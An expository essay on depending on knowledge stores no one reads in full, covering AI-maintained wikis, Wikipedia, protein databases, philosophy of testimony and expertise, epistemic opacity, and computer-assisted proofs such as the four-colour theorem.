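# Knowledge systems that no one reads in full: dependence, the comparison with the internet, and unchecked error

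## What it means for a society to depend on knowledge nobody has read

Modern societies keep much of what they know in stores too large for any one person to read, such as research libraries, online encyclopedias and scientific databases. People act on individual entries every day, usually without asking who wrote them or whether anyone has looked at them since. In 2026, a newer kind of store, in which artificial intelligence writes and updates the entries, became popular among researchers and writers.

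In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes a wiki, or set of linked pages, that he built for himself. He gave a language model the archive of his newsletter back to 2020, and the model wrote pages on the people, companies and concepts in it. Each morning he saves a handful of news stories, and a script works out where they belong in the wiki. After about a month the wiki had more than 1,440 pages. The page on Meta had more than 12,000 words and over 1,300 links to other pages. Most of Newton's own work is upkeep, such as repairing the code when a process stops running. He took the pattern from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), who writes in *LLM Wiki* that the owner should expect to write the pages "never (or rarely)".

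A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It writes by predicting a short piece of text, adding it to what is already there, and predicting again. This procedure doesn't require looking up facts, so a model can produce a false sentence, usually called a "hallucination", as fluently as a true one. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as search and file editing. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result as more text. The model then outputs the next command, and the process repeats until the task is done.

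A knowledge system is a store of claims, together with the people, rules and machines that add to it, correct it and answer from it. Newton's wiki, a national library and Wikipedia are all examples. A copy of Wikipedia on a disk in a drawer holds the same claims as the live site did on the day of copying, but it lacks the people, rules and machines that would correct them. Machines were important even before language models. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports that Wikipedia took an average of 5.7 edits a second in 2024, and that nearly 40 percent of them came from approved bots, programs that fix links, update statistics and undo vandalism.

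### Four different ways of being unread

"Nobody has read it" can mean any of these about a knowledge system:

- Reading is divided: no one has read all of it, though every part has readers.
- Some parts have no readers.
- There is no overview: no one understands how the parts fit together.
- No one could check it.

A body of knowledge may be something that no one has read in full, no one can check, or no one has an overview of. People often wrongly infer one of these conditions from another. No one reads a telephone directory through, but every subscriber has at least looked up his own line, everyone understands alphabetical order, and one call settles whether a number is right. A million people may have read a single page reporting a private conversation between two people who are now dead, yet none of them can check a word. A company may have a dozen contracts, each open to checking and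 familiar to the manager who signed it, but lack the overview that would show that a clause in one puts the company in breach of another.

### The arithmetic of reading

English Wikipedia is the best example of divided reading, because its size is on record. Seets and colleagues put it at around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 38 years without stopping, or 114 years at eight hours a day.

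The English Wikipedia grew from 5.9 million to 6.9 million articles between January 2020 and January 2025, or roughly 550 a day. Wikipedia's page on its size gives a mean length of about 717 words. If the new articles were of average length (many surely start out shorter), they would add close to 400,000 words a day. Reading those would take about 26 hours, so even someone who never slept would fall behind on the new articles alone.

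The Library of Congress' *General Information* page lists more than 25.77 million catalogued books for fiscal year 2023, which would take 70,000 years to read at a book a day. An agent-maintained knowledge base, whose entries AI agents write, link, revise and delete with little or no human editing, can be far smaller. Karpathy's has about 400,000 words, according to VentureBeat, and would take 27 hours to read. The owner of a wiki that size could read all of it, so if it goes unread, it is because they have other things to do.

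The large numbers are harmless on their own. A person who looks up the date of a treaty needs only one sentence to be right; the other 5 billion words could be wrong without affecting him. People can also share the reading. Wikipedia has more than 600,000 active users (account holders who have made an edit in the past 30 days), and 45 percent of them contribute to the English edition. If those 270,000 or so people split the English text evenly, each would have about 18,500 words to read, which would take an hour and a quarter.

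No one organises the reading like that. People read what interests them, so some parts go unread, as they would even in an encyclopedia a hundredth the size. The arithmetic at least shows that no one can vouch for the whole from personal reading. Anybody who calls English Wikipedia reliable is judging from samples, or trusting how its editors write and correct it.

### Parts without readers

Attention on Wikipedia is very uneven, but a great many of the less popular pages still get a few visitors. Srinivasa Desikan, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *The Head and Tail of Wikipedia*, ranked pages by monthly views and found that 11.55 percent of the English edition's pages drew 88.14 percent of the views in their example month. Morris, in *In search of the least viewed article on Wikipedia*, took a random sample of about 32,000 articles and found that the median article had a little under 1,000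 views in 2021. The least viewed articles Morris could find in the whole encyclopedia were two on species of moth, with three views each that year. Even those views were probably accidental, because the evidence suggests that most visits to such pages come from people pressing the "Random article" button.

Cornell University's library examined about 1.49 million records of printed books that it acquired between 2001 and 2018, and found 68,355 books that no other library in a worldwide catalogue held and that no one had ever borrowed. It concluded that, in all likelihood, only their authors, publishers and a few buyers had ever read them. They included 758 of the roughly 1,230 books in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. Borrowing records miss people who read at the shelf, so the true number of unread books is somewhat lower. Some unread books may also find readers later. *Factors Affecting the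 Use of Print and Electronic Books*, a study of Bowling Green State University's library, found that 74 percent of the printed titles bought in 2008–2009 had been used by late 2014, against 49 percent of those bought in 2012–2013.

Still, every one of Cornell's 68,355 books had at least one reader, the person who wrote it. For most of history that was nearly guaranteed, and it is easy to overlook how valuable it was that someone had thought about each claim and was willing to write it down. Mass production weakens this guarantee, and bots remove it. Morris points to a 12-word Wikipedia article titled "Pottallinda", whose creator made dozens of almost identical ones within a minute. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has few active users but 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except the English one. Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson,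 creates articles there in bulk. It was doing so years before the current language models, so an encyclopedia that no one wrote and hardly anyone reads is not new.

Gene and protein databases are the extreme case among the older systems. UniProt, a catalogue of proteins, held 203,130,941 entries in January 2026 (UniProt, 2026). An expert curator evaluates each entry in the reviewed part, and automated systems annotate the rest (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024). The reviewed part held 574,627 entries, or 0.28 percent of the total.

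Agent-maintained knowledge bases fall somewhere in between, depending on the owner's habits. A writer at R&D World keeps one with roughly 760 pages and has reviewed about 430 of them thoroughly enough to publish. The other 330 or so are drafts and skeletons, and quite possibly no person has read some of them in full.

"Reader" here means a person, because a person may notice that something is wrong and say so. Programs also fetch these pages, and Seets and colleagues count more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by crawlers, AI bots and other programs in 2025. But a crawler that copies a page doesn't notice or report errors, and it can carry the page's claims to other places before any person has seen them.

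### Parts that no one fits together

A library's catalogue shows where each book is, but librarians don't try to make the books agree, and nobody faults the library when two of them contradict each other. Protein databases are more uniform, since every entry has the same fields and the curators know the rules that fill them, but those rules don't tell the curators how 203 million results bear on one another. Wikipedia's editors do try to make the material within each article agree. An agent-maintained wiki is meant to go further, because its owner gives the agent the job of fitting new material into old pages. The owner can't easily tell whether the agent does that job well without reading both sides of each of those 1,300 links.

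Without an overview, contradictions go undetected, as with the company's contracts, and nobody draws the conclusions that the store already supports. Suppose one entry records that a drug slows the body's clearance of some compound, and another, in a different field, records that a build-up of the compound damages the heart. Both entries have careful readers and both are true. Together they imply that the drug is dangerous, but no one knows it. Logicians call this distributed knowledge, meaning what a group could deduce by pooling what its members know, whether or not any member has deduced it.

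### Unverified, unverifiable, and the record in between

A claim is unverified if no one has checked it yet, though a check is possible. It is unverifiable if the people who rely on it lack the time, skill or access to check it. The same claim can therefore be unverified for one person and unverifiable for another. For example, a sentence in one of Cornell's 758 unborrowed Khmer books is unverified for a scholar in Ithaca who reads Khmer, but unverifiable for nearly everyone else.

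UniProt's unreviewed entries are also too numerous for people to verify one at a time. The International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights* notes that UniProt now uses a language model to name the functions of proteins, and warns that a curator needs to validate machine predictions. That is reasonable for a single entry, but checking all 202.6 million unreviewed entries would take about 100,000 working years, assuming an hour for each.

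The last of the four conditions, "no one could check it", is the extreme case of an unverifiable claim. None of the systems above consists entirely of such claims. Wikipedia's articles cite sources, readers can open library books, and a laboratory can test what a protein does. Newton's wiki links its timelines to the original stories, which he opens before he writes or speaks about them.

Provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what was done to it on the way, lets a reader check the claim. For example, a reporter might record an interview, a program transcribe it, and an agent condense the transcript into one line of a wiki. If the whole chain is on file, a reader who doubts the line can go back to the recording. If someone deletes the recording and the transcript, the line looks the same but can no longer be verified. The R&D World wiki requires a citation for every factual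 sentence, runs an automatic test that fails any page that breaks the rules, and records each automated edit in a ledger. These rules make checking possible but don't replace it, since a cited source may not support the sentence.

### What it is to depend on such a system

How much people depend on a knowledge system is determined by what they would lose if it failed or were wrong and whether they have a fallback, not by how many people read it. Hardly anyone would suffer if one of the two moth articles were false, so it's possible that nobody depends on an entry with no readers. But a laboratory may depend heavily on a protein entry that no curator has seen if it plans a year's experiments around it. Whether people can be said to *know* what they take from such a system is a separate question, which the philosopher John Hardwig pressed in the 1980s.

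Failing and being wrong are very different. When a system goes down, its users find out at once and turn to whatever else they have. When it is wrong, it goes on working, and the fallback sits unused because no one sees a reason to reach for it. A rough formula brings this out:

exposure = S × (1 − n × r)

Here S is the loss at stake, n is the chance that users notice the trouble in time, and r is the share of the loss that their fallback would make good. Suppose the fallback is good, with r at 0.9. In an outage n is close to 1, so the exposure is about a tenth of the stake. If users notice only one error in ten, n is 0.1, and the same fallback leaves them exposed to 91 percent of the stake. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry between outages and errors does not depend on them. A fallback against error must also draw on different material. A second website that copied its text from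 the first will work in an outage but won't protect users from a mistake in that text.

By this measure, Newton does not depend much on his wiki for what he publishes, because he goes back to the originals. He may depend on it more for ideas about what to publish. He recently pitched a podcast segment after the agent gathered several stories on a page called "AI and Congress". The stakes there are low, but n is near zero, and nothing would have alerted him if the agent had missed those stories.

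A fallback that works for one person may not work for a whole society at once. Someone who distrusts an encyclopedia can ask a librarian. The Library of Congress answered more than 681,000 reference requests in fiscal 2023, but Wikipedia's articles average about 508 million views a day, so they receive that many views in less than two minutes. A page view is a much smaller thing than a question to a librarian, but if even one view in a thousand stood for a question that somebody needed answered, the library would have to answer about 270 times as many requests a year to meet that need.

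## Whether one can know what one cannot check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it, and many couldn't judge the statistics if they did. Their belief is an example of epistemic dependence, meaning that it rests on reasons that someone or something else has and they don't. It is less clear whether they *know* that smoking causes cancer. On the standard analysis, a person knows a claim if they believe it, it is true, and they have good reasons to believe it. Here the researchers seem to be the ones who have the good reasons.

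Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that the layperson can have good reasons all the same. If A is the expert, B the layperson and p the claim, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A has evidence for p, because A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for.
2. B has no such evidence, may be unable to gather it, and may not even understand it.
3. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry and has good reasons to believe p.
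4. Anyone with good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe p thereby has good reasons to believe p.
5. So B can rationally believe p without having the evidence for it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Hardwig supports mainly by pointing out what would follow from rejecting it. Nobody can gather the evidence for more than a few of their beliefs, so without step 4, a large share of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and that share would grow as the society learned more. This is a good reason to accept some principle of this kind, but it doesn't establish how good B's reasons about A have to be. For example, a diploma and twenty years of successful treatment are both reasons to think that a doctor knows her subject, but they are not equally good.

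Hardwig also draws a stronger conclusion, that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on his illness and diagnoses himself will usually do worse than one who defers to the doctor. He can raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether they are good. If he asks a second doctor about the first, he still depends on doctors, now on two of them. But a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is lying, biased or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he may have to suspend judgment.

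Hardwig's oddest claim is that B's reasons aren't evidence for p at all. He notes that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A's research, and that a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with someone who has the evidence. Almassi (2007) rejects the claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates B's evidence from the evidence people have collectively. If B learns that a careful toxicologist believes a compound is poisonous, B should become more confident that it is, and it would be strange to deny that B has acquired evidence. But a committee that has already weighed the toxicologist's experiments shouldn't treat B's opinion as further evidence, because that would count the experiments twice. On either view the chain has to end somewhere, which is a difficulty for stores that nobody has read.

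### Who knows the mass of the Higgs boson

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily a beam of high-energy light produces "charmed" particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, explained to him how the team worked. About 50 physicists together spent perhaps 50 working years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups to go through more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require.

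The author lists of physics papers have since grown much longer. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) has several thousand authors. It combines data from the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. One name on its author list, J. E. Brau, also appears among the 99.

To see who knows the result, take a version of the work with only five people, adapted from a scheme of Hardwig's. Anna knows that the ATLAS detector measured energies accurately, and Bruno knows what mass the CMS data give. Carla takes Anna's word and works out the mass from the ATLAS data. Dev takes Carla's and Bruno's word and combines their two figures. Emma reads the paper. None of the five has all the evidence, yet Hardwig thinks that somebody must know the result, unless most of modern science never produces knowledge. He leaves his readers to choose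 between two answers:

- Dev and Emma know the mass vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know.
- No individual knows it, but the community that the five of them form does.

The community answer keeps the old idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it and understands it. It differs from distributed knowledge because Dev has drawn the conclusion. But it is hard to apply to outsiders. Suppose Emma, a theorist on neither team, uses the mass in a calculation. Either she doesn't know the figure she is using, or she joins the community by reading a paper, in which case membership requires very little. The vicarious answer fits her case better, and it also fits someone looking up a date in an encyclopedia. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, likewise proposes that believing on trust can ground knowledge.

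Who is responsible for the result is a separate question. If someone had faked part of the data, it would be absurd to blame several thousand people equally. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds that senior co-authors are responsible when a colleague they trusted blindly turns out to be dishonest, even if nobody could charge them with misconduct. On this view, a senior author who signs a paper is partly vouching that they looked hard at the people involved. The team of 99 could at least meet to argue over a draft, but a senior physicist on the Higgs paper can have known only a small fraction of the co-authors well enough to judge them.

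According to Rolin's *Trust in Science* (2020), Hardwig held in a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that a listener's belief is only as reliable as the speaker's character. The speaker has to be honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of his own knowledge. Even competence depends on character, because keeping up with a field takes discipline.

On a rival view, scientists can trust one another because self-interest deters fraud, which would end a career. Hardwig replied that better institutions can reduce the need for good character but that none is "people-proof". Rolin also reports the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold's objection that the self-interest view assumes misconduct is always detected and punished. Peer reviewers don't audit every stage of the research, and a journal or university can impose discipline only locally. Rolin finds it more plausible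 that character and incentives supplement each other. In a collaboration of thousands, trust presumably has to depend more on incentives.

### Whether a speaker's word is enough

Hardwig's step 3 requires B to have good reasons to think well of A. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs such reasons. They call the subject testimony, meaning any case of one person telling another something, in or out of court.

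Reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker only if he has enough evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. Anti-reductionists think that he may believe what people tell him unless he has a reason not to. In the version Faulkner describes in *Testimony and Trust*, the listener doesn't need to judge that the testimony is good, only to refrain from judging that it is bad. The main argument for anti-reductionism is that no one has personally checked enough of what other people say to conclude that they are generally reliable, so if belief required that evidence, hardly anyone would be entitled to believe anything he was told.

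Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that even a small child may have evidence that people talk about what they know. Adults mostly talk to young children about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, and the child can see that the speaker sees them too. Goldman doesn't press the point, and he mentions a difficulty. Babies may have to assume that people are talking about what is in front of them in order to work out what the words mean, in which case they make the assumption before they have evidence for it.

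He is more confident that evidence about a speaker can cancel any default entitlement to believe them. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You may well be entitled to believe him. But if you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing the other way, you lose any such entitlement.

A language model that answers without looking anything up is a little like the man in the blindfold. It will be right far more often than he is, because it has learned from the writing of people who did look. But a reader who understands how it produces its answers has a reason to doubt them that he wouldn't have with an ordinary speaker, so even an anti-reductionist should then want evidence of reliability, as the reductionist did from the start. The two schools still disagree about someone who reads a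 wiki page without knowing that a machine wrote it. An anti-reductionist can say that this reader is entitled to believe the page, while a reductionist will say that he first needs evidence that it is reliable.

Dependence on testimony can also shrink after the belief is formed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, and then a card arrives from Joan with an Arkansas postmark. The belief then depends much less on Mary. A link from a wiki page to its source can reduce dependence on the page in the same way, if the reader opens it.

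### Goldman's tests, when no expert has read the page

Goldman mainly asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He thinks Hardwig gave too little attention to the reasons a novice can have for ranking them, and he lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records. This evidence is harder to use for a page that an AI agent wrote and no human expert has read.

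A novice usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but he can watch two experts debate and notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. If no one has read a page, no one has argued against it. A reader could have a second model do so, but Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, since skilled debaters give them too. Language models reply smoothly on almost any subject, so the reader would learn little from that.

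Agreement among experts is worth something only under a condition that Goldman states in terms of probability. If X and Y are experts and H is the claim, then Y's agreement adds to X's opinion only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A follower who believes whatever his guru believes is certain to agree with him whether H is true or false. Both sides of the inequality are then 1, so a thousand such followers add no evidence. Suppose instead that Y checks X's work, and would endorse it nine times in ten if H were true and three times in ten if H were false. Y's agreement then triples the odds in favour of H. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that agreement without independence is not always worthless, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers choose their guru, for example, and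 if people tend to choose reliable gurus, a large following is some evidence for what the guru believes. The inequality then holds, but it is harder for an outsider to tell which followers to ignore. A second language model that learned from much the same text as the first may well repeat the first model's mistakes, so its agreement could add very little.

Although no expert has assessed the page, experts can assess the system that wrote it and give that system a kind of credential, much as a medical board licenses a doctor without reviewing every later diagnosis. The comparison is limited because a wiki's owner can switch to a different model overnight, and the assessment won't apply to the new one.

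A reader who doesn't understand the subject can also ask whether the people behind a claim have an interest in it. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. For a page written by an agent, the relevant interests are those of the company that built the model and the person who runs the wiki. If neither has a stake in what the page says, the reader has less reason to suspect bias, but the page may still contain unintentional errors.

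The track record survives best. A novice can use it even when he can't answer the questions himself because, as Goldman points out, a question can be hard now and easy later. Ordinary people today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. In the same way, Newton finds out whether his agent summarised a story correctly when he opens the original, without needing an expert. But a record of this kind covers only the sort of claim that somebody eventually checks, so it is little help with a claim about what a dead politician privately intended.

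### When the chain ends in a machine

A chain of testimony can pass through a machine or end there. Newton's agent condenses stories that reporters wrote, so a correct summary leads back to a person who spoke to the sources. But if the agent compares two pages that nobody has compared and writes down what follows from them, no one has put that evidence together. The same is true of UniProt's unreviewed entries. Hardwig requires the chain to end with someone who has the evidence, and in these cases there may be no such person.

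Some philosophers doubt that a machine can take that person's place. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites Freiman and Miller's *Can artificial entities assert?* (2020), among other works, for the claim that AI systems lack justified beliefs and communicative intentions of the human kind. If testimony requires these, then an agent's false sentence is a malfunction rather than a lie or an honest mistake. Rolin describes a related distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew between trust and mere reliance. People can feel betrayed, and not just disappointed, when someone they trust lets them down. On this view, the reader of an agent's page should treat the agent as he would a thermometer, by finding out how often it is wrong and taking any complaint to whoever made it or put it there.

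But people do learn the temperature from thermometers. According to reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues apply this to AI in a footnote, where they say that a system doesn't need to understand the truth to yield justified outputs, so long as it reliably tracks it. Reliabilists can therefore accept that machines do not testify and still hold that people gain knowledge from them. A similar question arises in mathematics about proofs that only a computer has checked.

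It is hard to say what the process is reliable *at*. Suppose a language model answers 99 percent of common questions correctly but only 60 percent of obscure ones, and nine questions in ten are common. It is then right about 95 percent of the time. Someone with an obscure question could go badly wrong by relying on that overall figure, and the answer may read as confidently as any other. A thermometer has the advantage that its maker can print its working range on the case.

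Even a process that is reliable at the right thing may not satisfy Hardwig. Suppose two people each use a wiki that looks well kept, but only one of the wikis is accurate. A reliabilist can say that only the reader of the accurate one has justified beliefs, although neither reader has done anything to find out whether his wiki is accurate. Hardwig also requires the layperson to have good reasons to think that his source is good. This is more demanding, but it is the only part a reader can do something about. Neither account settles who answers for a mistake. Thousands of people signed the Higgs paper, but an agent's page may have only an owner who has never read it.

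### Conditions for trusting an artificial source

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, leaving aside whether machines have beliefs. It works without sustained human input toward goals such as acquiring information and avoiding error, and its actions change the body of knowledge around it. An agent that reorganised a public archive on its own initiative would qualify. They justify this definition by arguing that ethics and safety depend on how agents affect people, whatever goes on inside the agents.

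This is a reasonable argument about harm, but it doesn't show that anyone is entitled to believe what an agent writes. For that, Marchal and colleagues set three conditions:

- **Competence.** An agent should meet agreed standards in each field before wide deployment, and experts should supervise the testing. It should separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It should also keep its knowledge consistent over time, so that when it learns of a new pope it updates whatever else depends on who the pope is.
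- **Falsifiability.** People should be able to prove the agent wrong. It should give its evidence, show how much weight it put on conflicting sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Virtuous behaviour.** The agent should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its conclusions when the evidence changes.

The authors argue for these conditions by comparison with human experts and draw on Hardwig for the moral side of trust. Their list of virtues is close to his account of good character, but they require only the behaviour, not any inner state behind it. They don't show that any existing system meets the conditions, or that one that did would be safe to rely on. They report that current models often confuse fact with opinion and tend to be overconfident. Their employer builds such systems, which also matters by the test of interests,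 although these admissions reflect poorly on its products.

Falsifiability is the condition furthest from being met. When a model writes out its reasoning, the text may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that a faithful account will require advances in the study of models' internal workings, and that the methods may not scale to the largest models. Even a faithful account would be of limited use to a layperson who couldn't assess the evidence in it. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which the mere presence of an explanation gave people misplaced confidence.

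The rest of the framework consists of proposals that nobody has yet tried as a whole. One proposal is to keep cryptographic records of which agent produced a piece of content and on whose authority. The paper concedes that these records would establish where the content came from, not whether it is true. It also says that some of the harms the framework is meant to prevent, such as loss of skill, could take years to become measurable.

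The paper describes its "knowledge sanctuaries" only briefly. These would be protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference for checking other material. The paper leaves open who would choose the contents or pay for the vetting. The reviewed part of UniProt is already similar, though it covers only a small fraction of the database. With a sanctuary, the chain behind each claim inside it could again end with a person who has evidence, but readers would still need some other reason to trust the source of any claim outside it.

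## Not understanding a system and not being able to check it

An obvious way to decide whether to trust a source is to find out how it reaches its answers. This can be impossible with a large computer program, because it takes more steps than anyone could follow. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called such a process epistemically opaque. On his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all.

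Opacity therefore depends on the person. A tax calculation may be opaque to the client but not to the accountant, and it stops being opaque to the client once he has worked through it. A climate simulation that performs trillions of operations is essentially opaque to everyone, since nobody lives long enough to go through them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that opacity comes in degrees, so a simulation is less opaque to a modeller who knows most of the steps than to one who knows none.

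Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person can fail to know the steps of a computation. She may have no access to them, for example because the machine discards them as it runs. Or she may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, meaning she can't check all of it in the time she has. Saving a log of every operation gives her access, but if the log has a trillion lines, she still can't survey it. The philosopher Julian Newman thinks good software engineering prevents opacity, because errors are easier to find in a program made of well-separated parts. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also hides detail on purpose, so a programmer can use a component without knowing how it works.

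Opacity long predates computers, and it doesn't by itself rule out knowledge. According to a 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, many of our own brain processes are inaccessible to us, even when we can track their inputs and outputs. A man who spots his sister in a crowd knows that it is her, though he can't list the steps by which he recognised her.

### Checking the answer instead of the process

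Humphreys' definition is about processes, but a user often needs to check only the result. Suppose a program reports that 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers by hand, without knowing how the program found them. The multiplication doesn't show that 1,009 and 1,013 are prime, so a user who needs prime factors has to check that separately.

Suppose a program adds up a column of a billion numbers. The user understands addition, but checking the total by hand at one number a second would take about 32 years without a break. The user can therefore understand the process perfectly and still be unable to check the answer without running another machine.

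Some claims in an agent-maintained wiki are easy to check, and others are hard. If a page says that a company made a promise in 2022 and links to the article that reported it, the reader can check the claim in a minute without knowing how the agent writes pages. If the page says that the company had never made such a promise before, the reader would have to go through everything the company had said, because no single document can confirm the claim.

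### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. Alfred Kempe offered a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

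Their method is easy to describe. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If it had a region with only three neighbours, one could remove that region and colour the rest with four colours, because the rest is a smaller map. The three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the missing region, so the map wouldn't need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions "reducible" if, like this one, it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. To prove the theorem, it is enough to list reducible arrangements and show that every map contains at least one.

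Kempe thought four cases were enough to prove the four color theorem. Appel and Haken needed 1,482 arrangements, according to *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), and used a computer to show that they were reducible. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633, but every correct proof so far has needed a computer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what a proof is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

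1. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally understood them, are convincing, surveyable and open to being written out in a formal language.
2. No one can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime.
3. People's confidence in the calculations depends on evidence about how well the machine and its programs work, much as a physicist's confidence depends on evidence about an instrument.
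4. So mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, and the idea of a proof has to stretch to allow for the kind of error that experiments are open to.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a computer uses the same methods as a mathematician, it produces a proof in the old sense, just as a proof that a student can't follow is still a proof. Fear of a mistake is fear that the proof is wrong, and doesn't show that the proof is a new kind of thing. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computer brings in an empirical element but denied that this was new, since anyone who does a long calculation by hand also trusts that they copied each figure correctly.

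Teller seems right about what a proof is. But Tymoczko also argued about how people know that the theorem is true, and part of that argument still holds. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with him that people know the theorem only with the help of experience, and added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a human's. Mathematicians at the time disagreed about which to trust. According to Secco and Pereira, Appel recalled an early talk at which listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

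Part of the disagreement comes from the word "survey". O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes local surveyability, the ability to check every step, from global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps would be enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since the outline above fits in a paragraph, but no human can check every step. Appel answered that a worried reader could write a similar program and run it on a different computer. Outsiders did examine the details, and in the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error, which Appel and Haken said did not affect the result.

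Inoue and colleagues hand even more of the work on cases to a machine. They use more than 8,200 arrangements to prove a stronger theorem, which leads to a faster way of colouring maps. Their programs must deal with over 2<sup>100</sup> possible surroundings for these arrangements. Checking them one by one at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years, so the programs sort them into groups and finish within a couple of hours on a powerful machine. Inoue and colleagues write that "no human needs to look at our configurations". Readers are meant to check the description of the algorithms, check that the code matches it, and run the code themselves if they have doubts.

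The team also asked Gemini, Google's language model, to check their work, but they warn that this does not guarantee correctness. They print Gemini's proposed description of its role, according to which the check ensured that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics".

No one seriously doubts the original four-colour theorem now, especially since 2005, when Georges Gonthier and his colleagues put the entire proof into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. But Cook observes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that there is still no proof that shows *why* four colours are enough. Mathematicians have checked the theorem about as thoroughly as they can check anything, without understanding it in that sense.

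### The classification of finite simple groups

Proofs written entirely by people can also be very hard to check. One example is the proof of the classification theorem, which lists every finite simple group. A group is a collection of moves, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing any two moves in a row has the same effect as a single move in the collection, and every move can be undone by a move in the collection. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, a little like prime numbers in arithmetic. Every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad classes or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> moves.

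Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, told a congress in Helsinki that the work was nearly done. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (1978), he admitted that mathematicians don't normally announce theorems as "almost proved", and predicted a proof of at least 5,000 journal pages. A grant abstract from the National Science Foundation, which funded a later revision, put the figure at 10,000 to 15,000. A specialist who checked ten pages a day would need four to six working years, so one person could check the proof, unlike Appel and Haken's calculations. The task is still daunting because the proof was spread over hundreds of articles, some of which relied on articles that nobody ever published, as Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018).

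The proof also had a gap, and mathematicians treated the theorem as proved for well over a decade before the gap was closed. The grant abstract, from the late 1980s, called the classification one of the major mathematical results of the past decade, but the proof for "quasithin" groups, which are small in a technical sense, was still incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in two volumes in 2004. *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), a talk abstract from Texas State University, gives that year as the completion of the "first draft".

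Gwern's *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* distinguishes a faulty proof of a true theorem from a false theorem. The gap turned out to be the first, less harmful kind, because closing it added no new groups to the list. The specialists had good reasons to expect this, but someone in another field who used the list had to trust them and probably didn't know that the proof was incomplete.

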